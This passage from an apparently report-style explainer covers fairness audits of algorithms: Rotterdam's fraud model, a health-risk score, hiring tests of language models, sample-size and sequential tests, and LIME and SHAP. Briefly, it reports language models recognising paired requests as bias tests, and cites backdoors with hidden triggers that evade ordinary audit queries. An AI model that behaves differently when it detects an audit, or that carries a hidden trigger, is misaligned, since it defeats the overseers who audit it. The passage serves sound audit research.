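The measure can show how much of the lender's 15-point gap comes from postcodes. Suppose that 60% of applicants born abroad live in listed postcodes, compared with 20% of those born in the country, and that the 4-point effect from the paired test applies equally to both groups. Postcodes then lower the approval rate by 2.4 points for the first group and 0.8 for the second. Assigning postcodes at random would put equal shares of both groups in listed areas and remove this 1.6-point difference, so the gap would fall from 15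 points to 13.4. The influence of postcode on the gap is 0.15 − 0.134 = 0.016. Most of the gap in this example comes from something else, perhaps income or time in the job, so removing postcodes from the model would do little to reduce it.

For this calculation, Datta and colleagues assume that the auditor controls every input and sees every output. They assume the auditor also knows the data on which the system operates, because the random draws come from that data.

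They tested the measure on models that predicted people's incomes from US census records. One model that used gender as an input showed a disparity of 0.286 between men and women. When they retrained it without gender, the disparity was 0.295, so an auditor who looked only at the disparity couldn't have told which version used gender. The influence of gender, however, fell from 0.036 to exactly zero. In another model, marital status contributed more to the gap between men and women than gender did. A feature like this, which is correlated with a protected attribute and carries its effect into the decisions, is called a proxy.

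Using a proxy for race doesn't always widen the disparity between racial groups. Datta and colleagues studied a model that predicted arrests and found that its use of drug history, which was correlated with race, reduced the disparity. Deleting every feature correlated with race, as an auditor might have recommended, would have made that model's results less equal.

Changing features one at a time can also miss their effects. Suppose a model approves only people who are both old and rich. For a young, poor applicant, changing only age or only income makes no difference. In the census data, more than half of the 19,537 people had no single feature whose replacement could change their result. The auditor can replace several features together, but then has to divide the combined effect among them. Datta and colleagues do this with Shapley values, which are also the basis of some popular explanation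 methods.

### Comparing groups: Rotterdam's fraud model

The simplest experiment is to run a pool of applicants through the model and compare the results for different groups, which is how an auditor would find the lender's 15-point gap. Datta and colleagues describe a rule of thumb in US employment practice that the selection rate for a protected group should be at least 80% of the rate for others. The lender would fail this test, because 47% is only 76% of 62%. The result applies only to people like those in the pool, so the auditor needs a pool that resembles the real applicants. Similarly, Diakopoulos considers data donated by real people to be better evidence about an online feed than the experiences of simulated users.

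An audit of a welfare-fraud model in Rotterdam combined group comparisons with paired tests. From 2017 to 2021, the city used the model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, and selected an average of about 1,000 a year for investigation. The model took 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, working with the magazine WIRED, sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries (*Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination*, 2023). Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam agreed to share its code. The city later handed over the model itself when it faced possible court action.

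Rotterdam refused to share the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. When the journalists inspected the code behind the charts, they found that the city had accidentally included real records, without names or postcodes. They used these records as their pool, but never obtained the labels showing which people had broken the rules.

For each of the 315 inputs, Lighthouse Reports ran two experiments. In the first, it scored the records as they were and checked whether people with a given characteristic were more likely to fall in the riskiest 10%. In the second, it made copies of the whole dataset that differed in that characteristic and compared the scores. For example, everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other.

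The two experiments produced different results. In the first, parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. When the journalists changed only parenthood, parents with one child were over-represented by a factor of just 1.09. Most of the first result therefore came from features that tend to go with being a parent, such as having been in a relationship. Women's average risk scores, by contrast, were 0.01 higher than men's in the original records but almost 0.02 higher when the journalists changed only gender. Other characteristics had partly offset the penalty for being a woman, so an auditor who ran only the first experiment would have underestimated it.

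Language had the largest of these effects. When the journalists set everyone's Dutch to poor, people were about 2.22 times as likely to be in the high-risk group as when everyone's Dutch was set to good. Ethnicity was not an input to the model, but about 20 of its inputs concerned language. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has concluded that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin. The auditors had both an experimental effect and a legal opinion about the feature, which the lender's auditor lacks. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions.

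The journalists had the full model file, but they produced their main figures by running the model on altered records. An auditor with unlimited queries and the same records could have produced the same figures without the file. Access to the code also let the journalists find a script for checking whether the model over-selected particular groups. Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script.

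Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that changing one characteristic for everybody creates some people who are unlikely to exist, such as someone over 60 with a young child. The training data contained few or no people like that, so the model's scores for them may mean little. Random replacement has the same problem because it deliberately breaks the links between features. To check their results, the journalists repeated every test on an artificial dataset that resembled the training data, and the results were mostly similar. This gives some reassurance, but the check would not reveal flaws that the artificial dataset shared with the original.

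The pool also differed from the city's real welfare population. About half the people in it had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. It contained 52 people under 27, while a representative pool of that size would have had about 880. These differences affected how many people were labelled high-risk. When the journalists changed everyone's data to describe a migrant mother, 26% of the pool passed the high-risk threshold, but nearly 50% did with a threshold that approximated the real population. The direction of the findings probably holds for real recipients, but the exact multiples may not.

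### Comparing scores with outcomes: the health-risk score

Without the fraud labels, Lighthouse Reports could not tell whether women broke the rules as often as men with the same score. To answer such a question, an auditor collects old scores, finds out what later happened to each person, and compares groups at the same score. Suppose that among the lender's borrowers with scores between 500 and 550, 8% of those born in the country default and 4% of those born abroad do. The model then overstates the risk of lending to people born abroad.

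The lender has no repayment record for people it refused, so this comparison covers only those it approved. Fraud records are also incomplete. A group may have more recorded fraud because its members commit more, or because investigators have looked at them more closely.

The best-known audit of this kind is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. It examined a commercial score that health systems in the United States used to find patients who needed extra care. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the system automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for a care programme. It flagged those from the 55th to the 96th for possible enrolment, depending on their doctor's input.

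Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their health records, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports. Among patients the model classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with similar scores. This happened because the model predicted the cost of care instead of illness. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, and their scores were too low. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

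The team had unusual access for outsiders. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, it had the model's scores, the data and objective the developer had used to build the model, and a rich set of linked patient outcomes. This is mainly what this report calls outside-the-box access. The team measured the illness gap by linking scores to health records, which an auditor who could only query the model could not have done. To explain the gap, the team needed to know what the developer had trained the model to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues write that researchers without such information can only guess at the mechanism.

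The result depended on the choice of outcome. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later paper that revisits the case, notes that the models predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. An auditor who compared the scores with later costs would probably have passed the model. The bias appears only when the auditor asks whether cost is the right thing to predict, which is a judgement about the programme's purpose.

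### Paired résumés and language models

Auditors now use paired tests on language models that screen job applicants. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using only query access. They wrote four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real US job postings, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone screen.

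The table shows four of the models. The last column gives the results of the cautious version of McNemar's test on the counts that Gao and colleagues report.

| Model and release | "Yes" only to the White name | "Yes" only to the Black name | Gap in favour of White names | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 points | 185.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 points | 143.1 |
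| GPT-oss-120b, August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 points | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 points | 104.3 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, as human employers had in the field experiments. Every later model showed either no clear gap or a gap in favour of Black names. Gao and colleagues think that changes in how companies train models after the initial training may explain the reversal. That is plausible, but their sample contains only one model from 2023, which is weak evidence about other models of that generation.

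GPT-oss-120b shows why the number of changed pairs matters. It had no significant gap, yet it gave the two names different answers in 2,803 pairs, more than one in nine. Some of these differences may be unrelated to the names, because language models can give different answers to identical requests even at their most predictable setting. An auditor can estimate how many by submitting some applications twice, unchanged.

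An audit's result also depends on which of the model's outputs the auditor examines. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini favoured women for phone screens by 1.85 percentage points. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked the same model and four others to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Each résumé had versions for men and women and for six racial or ethnic groups. Acting as a recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated on average $899 more for the male version. All five models gave the male version a higher average estimate, by between 0.98% and 2.82%.

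The two studies also differ in what they changed. Keita and colleagues varied names, titles and pronouns, but also descriptions, so that a man might be "decisive" where a woman was "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, they varied the descriptions separately from the names, titles and pronouns. The male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while the male name, title and pronouns did so in only four. Much of the apparent effect of gender therefore came from the wording of the descriptions. People do describe men and women differently, so changing everything together may be closer to real life, but the result doesn't show that the models penalise a woman whose résumé is otherwise identical to a man's.

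Unrealistic test conditions can hide a bias too. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic context to the hiring task. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

A language model may also recognise a paired test, which the lender's model cannot do. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage. When they showed a model four identical applications side by side under different names, it always ranked them equal. When asked what these requests were for, the models described 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias. But the models also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties are not evidence that they were hiding a racial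 preference. When an application arrived on its own, the models almost never volunteered that it was a bias test. Auditors of language models would therefore do better to send the two applications in a pair separately.

### Planted errors

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons between demographic groups, and none showed a significant difference after they corrected for multiple tests. A result like this could mean that the models treat the groups equally or that the audit is too weak to detect unequal treatment. To tell which, an auditor can plant an error of known size and see whether the audit detects it. With the lender, for example, the auditor could subtract 20 points from every score returned for one group and rerun the analysis. If the analysis doesn't show a drop of about 20 points, its findings of no difference aren't reliable.

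Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of four sizes in the triage rankings. The audit measured a planted 0.50 as 0.48 and a planted 0.25 as 0.19. It measured 0.10 as 0.08 and 0.05 as 0.03, but both results were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They wanted to check a disparity of only 0.067 that an earlier study had reported, so they had to collect many more hiring rankings before they could rule out a penalty of that size there. They could not rule it out in lending or triage.

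The audit can also find an effect that isn't there. In one part of the study, applications with Black names received an average rating of 3.01 out of 5, against 3.43 for White names. Vohra and Ravikiran found that their schedule had assigned the Black names to weaker applications. When they compared the names on the same applications, the difference almost disappeared. A paired design is supposed to prevent this mistake, and an auditor can catch it by checking that every group received the same applications.

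Datta and colleagues planted a different sort of fault. They gave the people in their data random US postcodes, labelled a fraction of the postcodes discriminatory, and refused every member of the protected group who lived in one. As they increased the fraction, the measured influence of gender rose almost in proportion. This result is reassuring, but it only shows that the audit can detect faults of this kind.

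### Faults nobody thought to test

Auditors find only the faults that their inputs trigger, and they choose most inputs to test for faults they already suspect. Casper and colleagues warn that the way an auditor designs queries biases the results. A model can pass simple tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its reasoning.

One remedy is to test every input, including those that look harmless. This is how Lighthouse Reports found that many recipients had the code "0" instead of a language in the variable for spoken language. These recipients were over-represented in the high-risk group, and Rotterdam admitted that it did not know what the code meant.

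An auditor cannot test every combination of inputs. Rotterdam's model has 315 inputs, which form 49,455 pairs, before counting the values each input can take or any combination of three. The journalists used interviews to decide which combinations to test. They spoke to more than a dozen people who had been through fraud investigations and built profiles from what they heard. The profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as that of a single Dutch man.

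Interviews can't reveal a fault that has not yet affected anyone. Casper and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could send millions of ordinary applications and never see the behaviour.

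## How many queries does a finding take?

An auditor needs to send enough queries to distinguish a real difference from chance. If the lender approves 5 of 10 applicants born in the country and 3 of 10 born abroad, the gap is 20 percentage points, but another twenty applicants could easily have shown no gap. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. Auditors can estimate beforehand how many queries they need, which ranges from a few hundred to many thousands.

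### The audit as a statistical test

Hardly any model has a fairness gap of exactly zero, so the auditor needs a tolerance, written δ, which is the largest gap the standard permits. The audit then chooses between two hypotheses:

- null hypothesis: fairness gap ≤ δ
- alternative hypothesis: fairness gap > δ

The auditor keeps the null hypothesis unless the results would be very surprising if it were true, which gives the lender the benefit of the doubt. In *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) say this setup suits outside audits, because rejecting the null hypothesis means concluding that the model is unfair. A provider that wants to prove its own model fair might swap the null and alternative hypotheses. Choosing δ is a policy decision that no formula can make, but Singh, Xia and colleagues suggest basing it on the unfairness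 of whatever came before the model, which for the lender might be its human loan officers.

An auditor can raise a false alarm about a model that is within the tolerance, or miss a violation by a model that exceeds it. A test's power is its chance of catching a real violation. Researchers typically accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% or 20% risk of a miss, according to Saaibi Meléndez, Botero-Rodríguez and Rincón Rodríguez (2023), in *Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis*.

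An audit can also be inconclusive, when the results fit both hypotheses reasonably well. This is easy to mistake for a pass, because a clean result may only mean that the audit was weak. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, add that the auditor may have examined the wrong features, and that the printed result looks the same in every case.

### The lender's sample size

Suppose δ is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The auditor wants to know whether the lender approves too few applicants born abroad, so the test is one-sided: it looks for a gap in that direction only. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power. Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare 2 Proportions* gives the formula for the number of applicants in each group, which with these error rates becomes:

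n = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (p₁ − p₂ − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates the auditor expects to find. The first bracket measures how much decisions vary from one applicant to the next. The other two numbers come from the bell curve: 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.842 to the 20% risk of a miss.

If the lender approves 50% of one group and 35% of the other, the calculation is:

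n = 0.4775 × 6.18 / 0.10² ≈ 295

The auditor therefore needs about 300 applicants per group, or 600 queries. The lender's rates in the earlier example, 62% and 47%, give almost the same answer because the gap is again 15 points. With rates of 50% and 42%, however, the auditor needs far more:

n = 0.4936 × 6.18 / 0.03² ≈ 3,390

The gap has roughly halved, but the number of applicants needed has risen more than elevenfold because the distance between the gap and the tolerance has shrunk from 10 points to 3. Random error in the measured gap falls only with the square root of the number of applicants, so halving the error takes four times as many people.

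| Approval rates | Gap | Distance above tolerance | Applicants per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 35% | 15 points | 10 points | about 300 |
| 50% and 40% | 10 points | 5 points | about 1,200 |
| 50% and 42% | 8 points | 3 points | about 3,400 |
| 50% and 44% | 6 points | 1 point | about 30,700 |

An auditor who guesses the rates wrongly can end up with a nearly useless audit. With 300 applicants per group, the measured gap must be almost 12 percentage points for the auditor to declare a violation. If the true gap is 8 points, the auditor will be able to declare one less than one time in five.

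Auditors can base their guesses on training data, earlier audits or a small pilot. Singh and colleagues still advise treating the result as a rough approximation. Their version of the formula uses 1.96 instead of 1.645, which would raise the first answer from about 300 to 375.

A provider needs a similar number of queries to prove compliance. If the lender's true gap is 2 points, the lender also needs about 3,400 applicants per group to show with the same confidence that the gap is below 5 points.

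### Groups that are too small

Sometimes too few applicants exist for an auditor to reach a finding. The journalists who audited Rotterdam's fraud model had only 52 people under 27 in their data, and an auditor who wants to study women under 27 with poor Dutch will have even fewer. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated the minimum group size for an auditor who tests only whether a group does worse than everybody else. If a model refuses half of all applicants, it must refuse at least 9 members of a group of 10 before the auditor has a statistically significant finding. If it refuses 90% of all applicants, the group needs at least 35 members for a significant finding, even when the model refuses all of them.

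Ferrara and colleagues object to fixed thresholds because they ignore group size. A rule that flags any gap above 20 points, whether the group has 10 members or 10,000, will flag some models for gaps that arose by chance in a tiny group.

Significance tests avoid that mistake but make it easy to overlook small groups. Roy and colleagues ran audits on artificial patient data, comparing patients by characteristics such as income and insurance. How often a characteristic produced a significant result correlated with the size of the gap between groups (rank correlation 0.56), but it correlated more strongly with the gap's size relative to the smallest gap the sample could detect (0.78). A small group's absence from a list of violations is therefore weak evidence that the model treats it well.

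### Checking after every query

An auditor who plans for 3,400 applicants per group will not need most of them if the gap turns out to be 30 points. The auditor could instead run the test as results come in and stop at the first significant one, but each look adds another chance of a false alarm. Ten separate audits of a lender exactly at the tolerance, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would produce at least one about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Ten looks at one growing sample add less risk than that because their data overlap, but an auditor may look many more than ten times. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which this practice sometimes raised the false-alarm rate above 50%.

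A sequential test allows for constant checking from the start. Chugg and colleagues build theirs as a bet. The auditor begins with an imaginary €1 and in each round draws one applicant from each group. In a simple version for the lender, the auditor multiplies the pot each time by

1 + 0.2 × (A − B − 0.05)

where A is 1 if the lender approves the applicant born in the country and 0 if not, and B is the same for the applicant born abroad. The pot grows by 19% when the lender approves only the first applicant, shrinks by 21% when it approves only the second, and shrinks by 1% when it treats them alike.

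If the gap is 5 points or less, this bet makes no money on average, and the chance that the pot ever reaches €20 is at most one in twenty. The auditor can therefore check the pot after every round and declare a violation if it reaches €20, while keeping the false-alarm risk to 5%. With approval rates of 50% and 35%, reaching €20 takes roughly 300 rounds on average. The full method adjusts the size of the stake along the way, but the expected number of rounds still grows at least as fast as 1/(gap − δ)² as the gap approaches the tolerance δ.

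Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, use a different test, which can also end in a finding of compliance. After each query, the auditor computes a likelihood ratio:

Λ = log [ highest L(p₁, p₂) with |p₁ − p₂| > δ ÷ highest L(p₁, p₂) with |p₁ − p₂| ≤ δ ]

L(p₁, p₂) is the probability of the decisions seen so far if the true approval rates were p₁ and p₂. The auditor finds the pair of rates that best fits the data while breaking the tolerance, then the best pair that respects it, and compares the two. The auditor stops when Λ reaches one of two boundaries:

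- Λ ≥ log(0.80 / 0.05) ≈ 2.77: violation
- Λ ≤ log(0.20 / 0.95) ≈ −1.56: compliance

At the upper boundary, the violating rates fit the data 16 times as well as the compliant ones. While this ratio is between the boundaries, the auditor keeps sending queries. If the budget runs out before the ratio reaches either boundary, the audit is inconclusive.

Suppose the lender has approved 75 of 150 applicants born in the country and 52 or 53 of 150 born abroad. Λ is then about 1.5, so the auditor continues the audit. If the approval rates stay the same until each group has 300 applicants, Λ reaches about 3.1 and the auditor declares a violation.

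### What scores and logits save

Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried their test on neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They compared men with women, set δ at 0.05 and allowed up to 4,000 queries. In some audits the auditor saw only the yes-or-no prediction, and in others either the score (a probability between 0 and 1) or the logit (the raw number that the network converts into that probability). In this report's terms, scores and logits are a modest form of grey-box access.

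The table gives the average number of queries over 20 runs for both groups combined. ACS is a 2018 survey of Californians, and Adult is an older benchmark. Every network in the table exceeds the tolerance.

| Data and network | True gap | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, larger network | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| ACS, smaller network | 8.9 points | 2,412 | 2,406 | 691 |
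| Adult, larger network | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| Adult, smaller network | 17.1 points | 215 | 114 | 75 |

Access to logits reduced the number of queries by about two-thirds in every row. Access to scores helped a good deal on Adult but hardly at all on ACS, where the gap was closer to the tolerance. The size of the gap mattered more than the type of access. An auditor who saw only decisions on Adult needed far fewer queries than one who saw logits on ACS.

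These averages slightly understate how many queries the test needs. With decisions only, 25% of the audits of the larger ACS network and 30% of those of the smaller one ended without a verdict, and the averages count those runs as if they had finished. Individual runs also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1,345 queries for the larger network, so an auditor may need far more queries than the average. Unlike the bet, this test has no guaranteed error rate, because Pitsiorlas and colleagues borrowed their boundaries from a simpler kind of test, though in practice most of its errors were failures to reach a verdict.

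A bigger caveat is that audits of scores and logits compare the groups' averages, which are a proxy for the gap in approvals that a regulator limits. Groups with the same average score can have different approval rates. Suppose a lender gives everyone in one group 510 points, and gives half of the other group 420 and half 600. Both groups average 510, but with a cut-off of 500, the lender approves all of the first group and half of the second.

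A 5-point tolerance on approvals doesn't correspond to any single tolerance on logits, so Pitsiorlas and colleagues had to set a separate one for logits. Some of the reduction in queries may come from where they set it. It seems sensible to use logits to quickly find where a problem is likely, then confirm it on the decisions themselves.

### Equal opportunity

The fairness gap counts everyone, including applicants who would never have repaid. A lender might reply that its groups differ in how many people can afford a loan. Equal opportunity is a standard that takes account of this, by comparing approval rates only among people with the good outcome:

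equal-opportunity gap = | approval rate among group A's repayers − approval rate among group B's repayers |

To measure equal opportunity, an auditor needs to know who would repay, and the lender has no such record for people it refused. Even with perfect records, the auditor needs to query more people, because only those who would repay count. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a model predicts income from US survey data. Detecting its 9-point fairness gap between White and Black people takes 855 people, while detecting its larger, 11-point equal-opportunity gap takes 1,379.

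Pitsiorlas and colleagues had similar trouble. On Adult, the two networks had equal-opportunity gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points, both above the tolerance. When the auditor saw only decisions, 80% and 70% of the audits ended without a verdict, and richer outputs did not consistently help. On ACS, where both networks complied, access to scores cut the average number of queries for the larger network from 2,711 to 1,060, but most audits with logits ran out of queries.

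A fixed-sample audit reached the right answer for both Adult networks every time, but the comparison isn't fair. The audit queried all 3,362 high earners in the test data, the same people Pitsiorlas and colleagues had used to calculate that answer.

### Choosing the next query

The auditors described so far draw people at random, but some queries are more informative than others. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) train two small stand-in models that both reproduce the answers already received. One has the largest gap compatible with those answers and the other has the smallest. The auditor then queries the inputs on which the stand-ins disagree most, retrains them and repeats until the two gaps are close together.

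The main test used a hate-speech filter with a planted bias. The gap was the difference between groups in AUROC, a score for how well the filter ranks hateful comments above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method estimated the gap to within 0.02 after 144 queries on average, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups.

That 41-fold saving is the best case. When the commercial model GPT-4.1-mini predicted people's professions from their biographies, the method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. For a looser estimate, within 0.05, it needed 148 instead of 212. The auditor also needs a large pool of labelled examples and must keep retraining the stand-ins, so the method reduces queries but requires more data and computing power.

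### The price of an explanation

Measuring a gap takes one query per person, while explaining individual predictions can take thousands. Mazhar and Galhotra (2026) compared the query counts in *CAFÉ*, a study of how to test machine unlearning, in which a provider tries to remove the influence of some information from a trained model. Their method, also called CAFÉ, tests whether a model still depends on a feature it is supposed to have forgotten. It changes the feature, updates any other features that depend on it, and checks whether the prediction changes.

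For the same 240 test cases, measuring the parity gap took 480 queries, and a full CAFÉ audit took between 6,240 and 31,200. KernelSHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, took about 2.5 million queries, or more than 10,000 per case, because it runs the model on many altered versions of each case.

The extra queries didn't produce a better answer to this question. When a provider had retrained a model without the feature, SHAP showed no influence for it, even though the feature still affected predictions through other features. The parity gap, which needs few queries, also did badly, detecting 18% of the faulty models on one benchmark and none on the other. CAFÉ detected them all, but it requires the tester to specify which features depend on which. An auditor should therefore decide which question to answer before comparing query counts. KernelSHAP's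 query count is also much less daunting for explaining a single refusal than for auditing a whole model.

### Fees and rate limits

Providers often charge for each query or limit how many a user can send. Suppose the lender allows 1,000 queries a day at one cent each. The auditor can test for a 15-point gap in a day for €6. Testing for an 8-point gap requires 6,800 queries, which would take a week and cost €68. Running KernelSHAP on 240 applicants would cost €25,000, which a regulator could afford, but it would take almost seven years, and the lender would surely have replaced the model by then. Even within a week, the lender could update the model, leaving the auditor with results from two different versions.

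Hartmann and colleagues say that fees and rate limits often make comprehensive audits infeasible, especially when auditors must repeat them after each update. Sending thousands of real people's records through a model can also conflict with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need.

A provider that sets the query limit also determines which violations an auditor can find. If the lender allows 200 queries, the auditor can test 100 people per group and has at least an 80% chance of catching a violation only if the gap is about 22 points or more. A lender with a gap of 15 points, three times the tolerance, would probably pass.

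## How do explanation methods make a complex model understandable?

An auditor who has only measured the lender's fairness gap cannot tell a refused applicant why the neural network gave them a low score. Post-hoc explanation methods leave the trained network unchanged and compute a simpler account of it, such as a curve, a short list of features or a rule. Global methods describe how the network treats applicants in general, while local methods describe a single decision.

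### The whole model

Partial dependence shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To study debts, an analyst takes 1,000 real applications, sets the debts in all of them to zero, runs them through the network and averages the results. The analyst repeats this with debts of €1,000, €2,000 and so on, then plots the averages as a curve. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, gives a formula that amounts to:

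PD(v) = (1/N) × Σ f(v, the other features of applicant i)

Here v is the value the analyst assigns to every applicant, f is the network's output, and the sum runs over all N applicants. The method works on any model because it needs only inputs and outputs. A curve with 21 levels of debt takes 21,000 queries.

Averages can hide effects on individual applicants. The paired test of postcodes was in effect a partial dependence calculation with two values, and the approval rates differed by 4 percentage points. Those two averages don't show that 40 applicants gained from a listed postcode.

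A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates the complex one. The analyst sends the network many applications, records its decisions, and trains a small decision tree or scorecard to reproduce those decisions rather than the actual repayments. The analyst then checks how often the two models agree on new applications. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) uses the term "fidelity" for how accurately the simple model captures the complex one.

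Rudin points out that fidelity can never be perfect, because a surrogate that always matched the network would make the network unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees with the network 90% of the time would give 10% of applicants reasons for a decision the network didn't make. Even when the outputs match, the surrogate may use different features from the network, as in the dispute over COMPAS and race.

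### LIME

A simple model has a better chance of being accurate if it only has to describe the network's behaviour near one application. This is the idea behind LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. For one refused applicant, it works like this:

1. Create several thousand variations of the application.
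2. Query the network on each one.
3. Give each variation a weight, π, that shrinks with its distance from the real application.
4. Pick a few features and fit a weighted sum, g, that minimises Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all variations z.

LIME outputs a short list of features, each with a positive or negative weight. Ribeiro and colleagues mostly worked with text and images, where LIME varies the input by removing words or patches of the image.

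"Why Should I Trust You?" tests LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The high accuracy came mostly from such quirks in the dataset, and the same kind of classifier scored 57.3% on religious and atheist websites.

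Ribeiro and colleagues also ran LIME on simple models whose important features they already knew, and it recovered more than 90% of those features on average. The analyst still has to decide how close a variation must be to the original application to count. LIME also generates the variations randomly, so two runs on the same application can produce different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns about this uncertainty, among others.

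### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses them to divide a model's output among its features. SHAP starts from the model's average output, before anything about the applicant is known, then adds the applicant's features one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. These changes depend on the order in which the features are added, so SHAP averages them over every possible order.

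Suppose a version of the lender's network uses only income and postcode and outputs a probability of approval. For one applicant, the probability is 0.30 with neither feature known, 0.50 with only income known, 0.35 with only postcode known, and 0.70 with both.

| Order | Income adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
| Postcode first | 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35 | 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05 |
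| Average | 0.275 | 0.125 |

The two averages add up to 0.40, the difference between 0.70 and 0.30. On its own, income adds 0.20 and postcode adds 0.05. The remaining 0.15 appears only when the network has both, and the method splits it equally between them.

For any number of features, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the average output when only the features in the set S are known. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before it. With two features, each share is one half.

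Lundberg and Lee show that only one way of dividing a model's output into a sum of feature contributions has these three properties: the contributions add up to the output, a missing feature contributes nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it at least as much as before. These properties make the division consistent, but not necessarily useful to the applicant.

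Calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating every combination of features. Four features have 16 combinations, but for the 315 inputs of Rotterdam's fraud model, the number of combinations has 95 digits. Kernel SHAP, which needed more than 10,000 queries per case in Mazhar and Galhotra's comparison, uses only a sample of the combinations. It fits a weighted sum, much as LIME does, with weights chosen to approximate the Shapley values.

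The analyst must also decide how to handle unknown features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes two versions. The observational version averages over people who resemble the applicant in the known features, while the interventional version fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones.

Suppose the lender adds place of birth to its form and the network ignores it. If the two groups are equally large, the approval rate is 54.5% overall and 47% for people born abroad. In the observational version, learning first that an applicant was born abroad lowers the expected approval rate by 7.5 points, so part of the result is attributed to place of birth. In the interventional version, none of it is. The interventional version better shows what the network uses, but an attribution of zero doesn't prove that the network treats the two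 groups equally.

Shapley values don't show a regulator whether a model should use postcode. Postcode's Shapley value would still be 0.125 if the law banned its use. Shapley values also don't show applicants what to change. If this applicant's postcode were replaced by a random one, the expected probability would fall from 0.70 to 0.50, a drop of 0.20 rather than 0.125.

Even the sign of a feature's contribution can mislead. Lundberg and Lee show that when a model is a simple weighted sum, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. The lender's scorecard subtracts 5 points per €1,000 of debt, so an applicant who owes €12,000 gets a contribution of −20 if the average debt is €8,000, but +15 if the average is €15,000. In the second case the debt appears to help the applicant, although paying it off would raise the score by 60 points.

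### Anchors and counterfactuals

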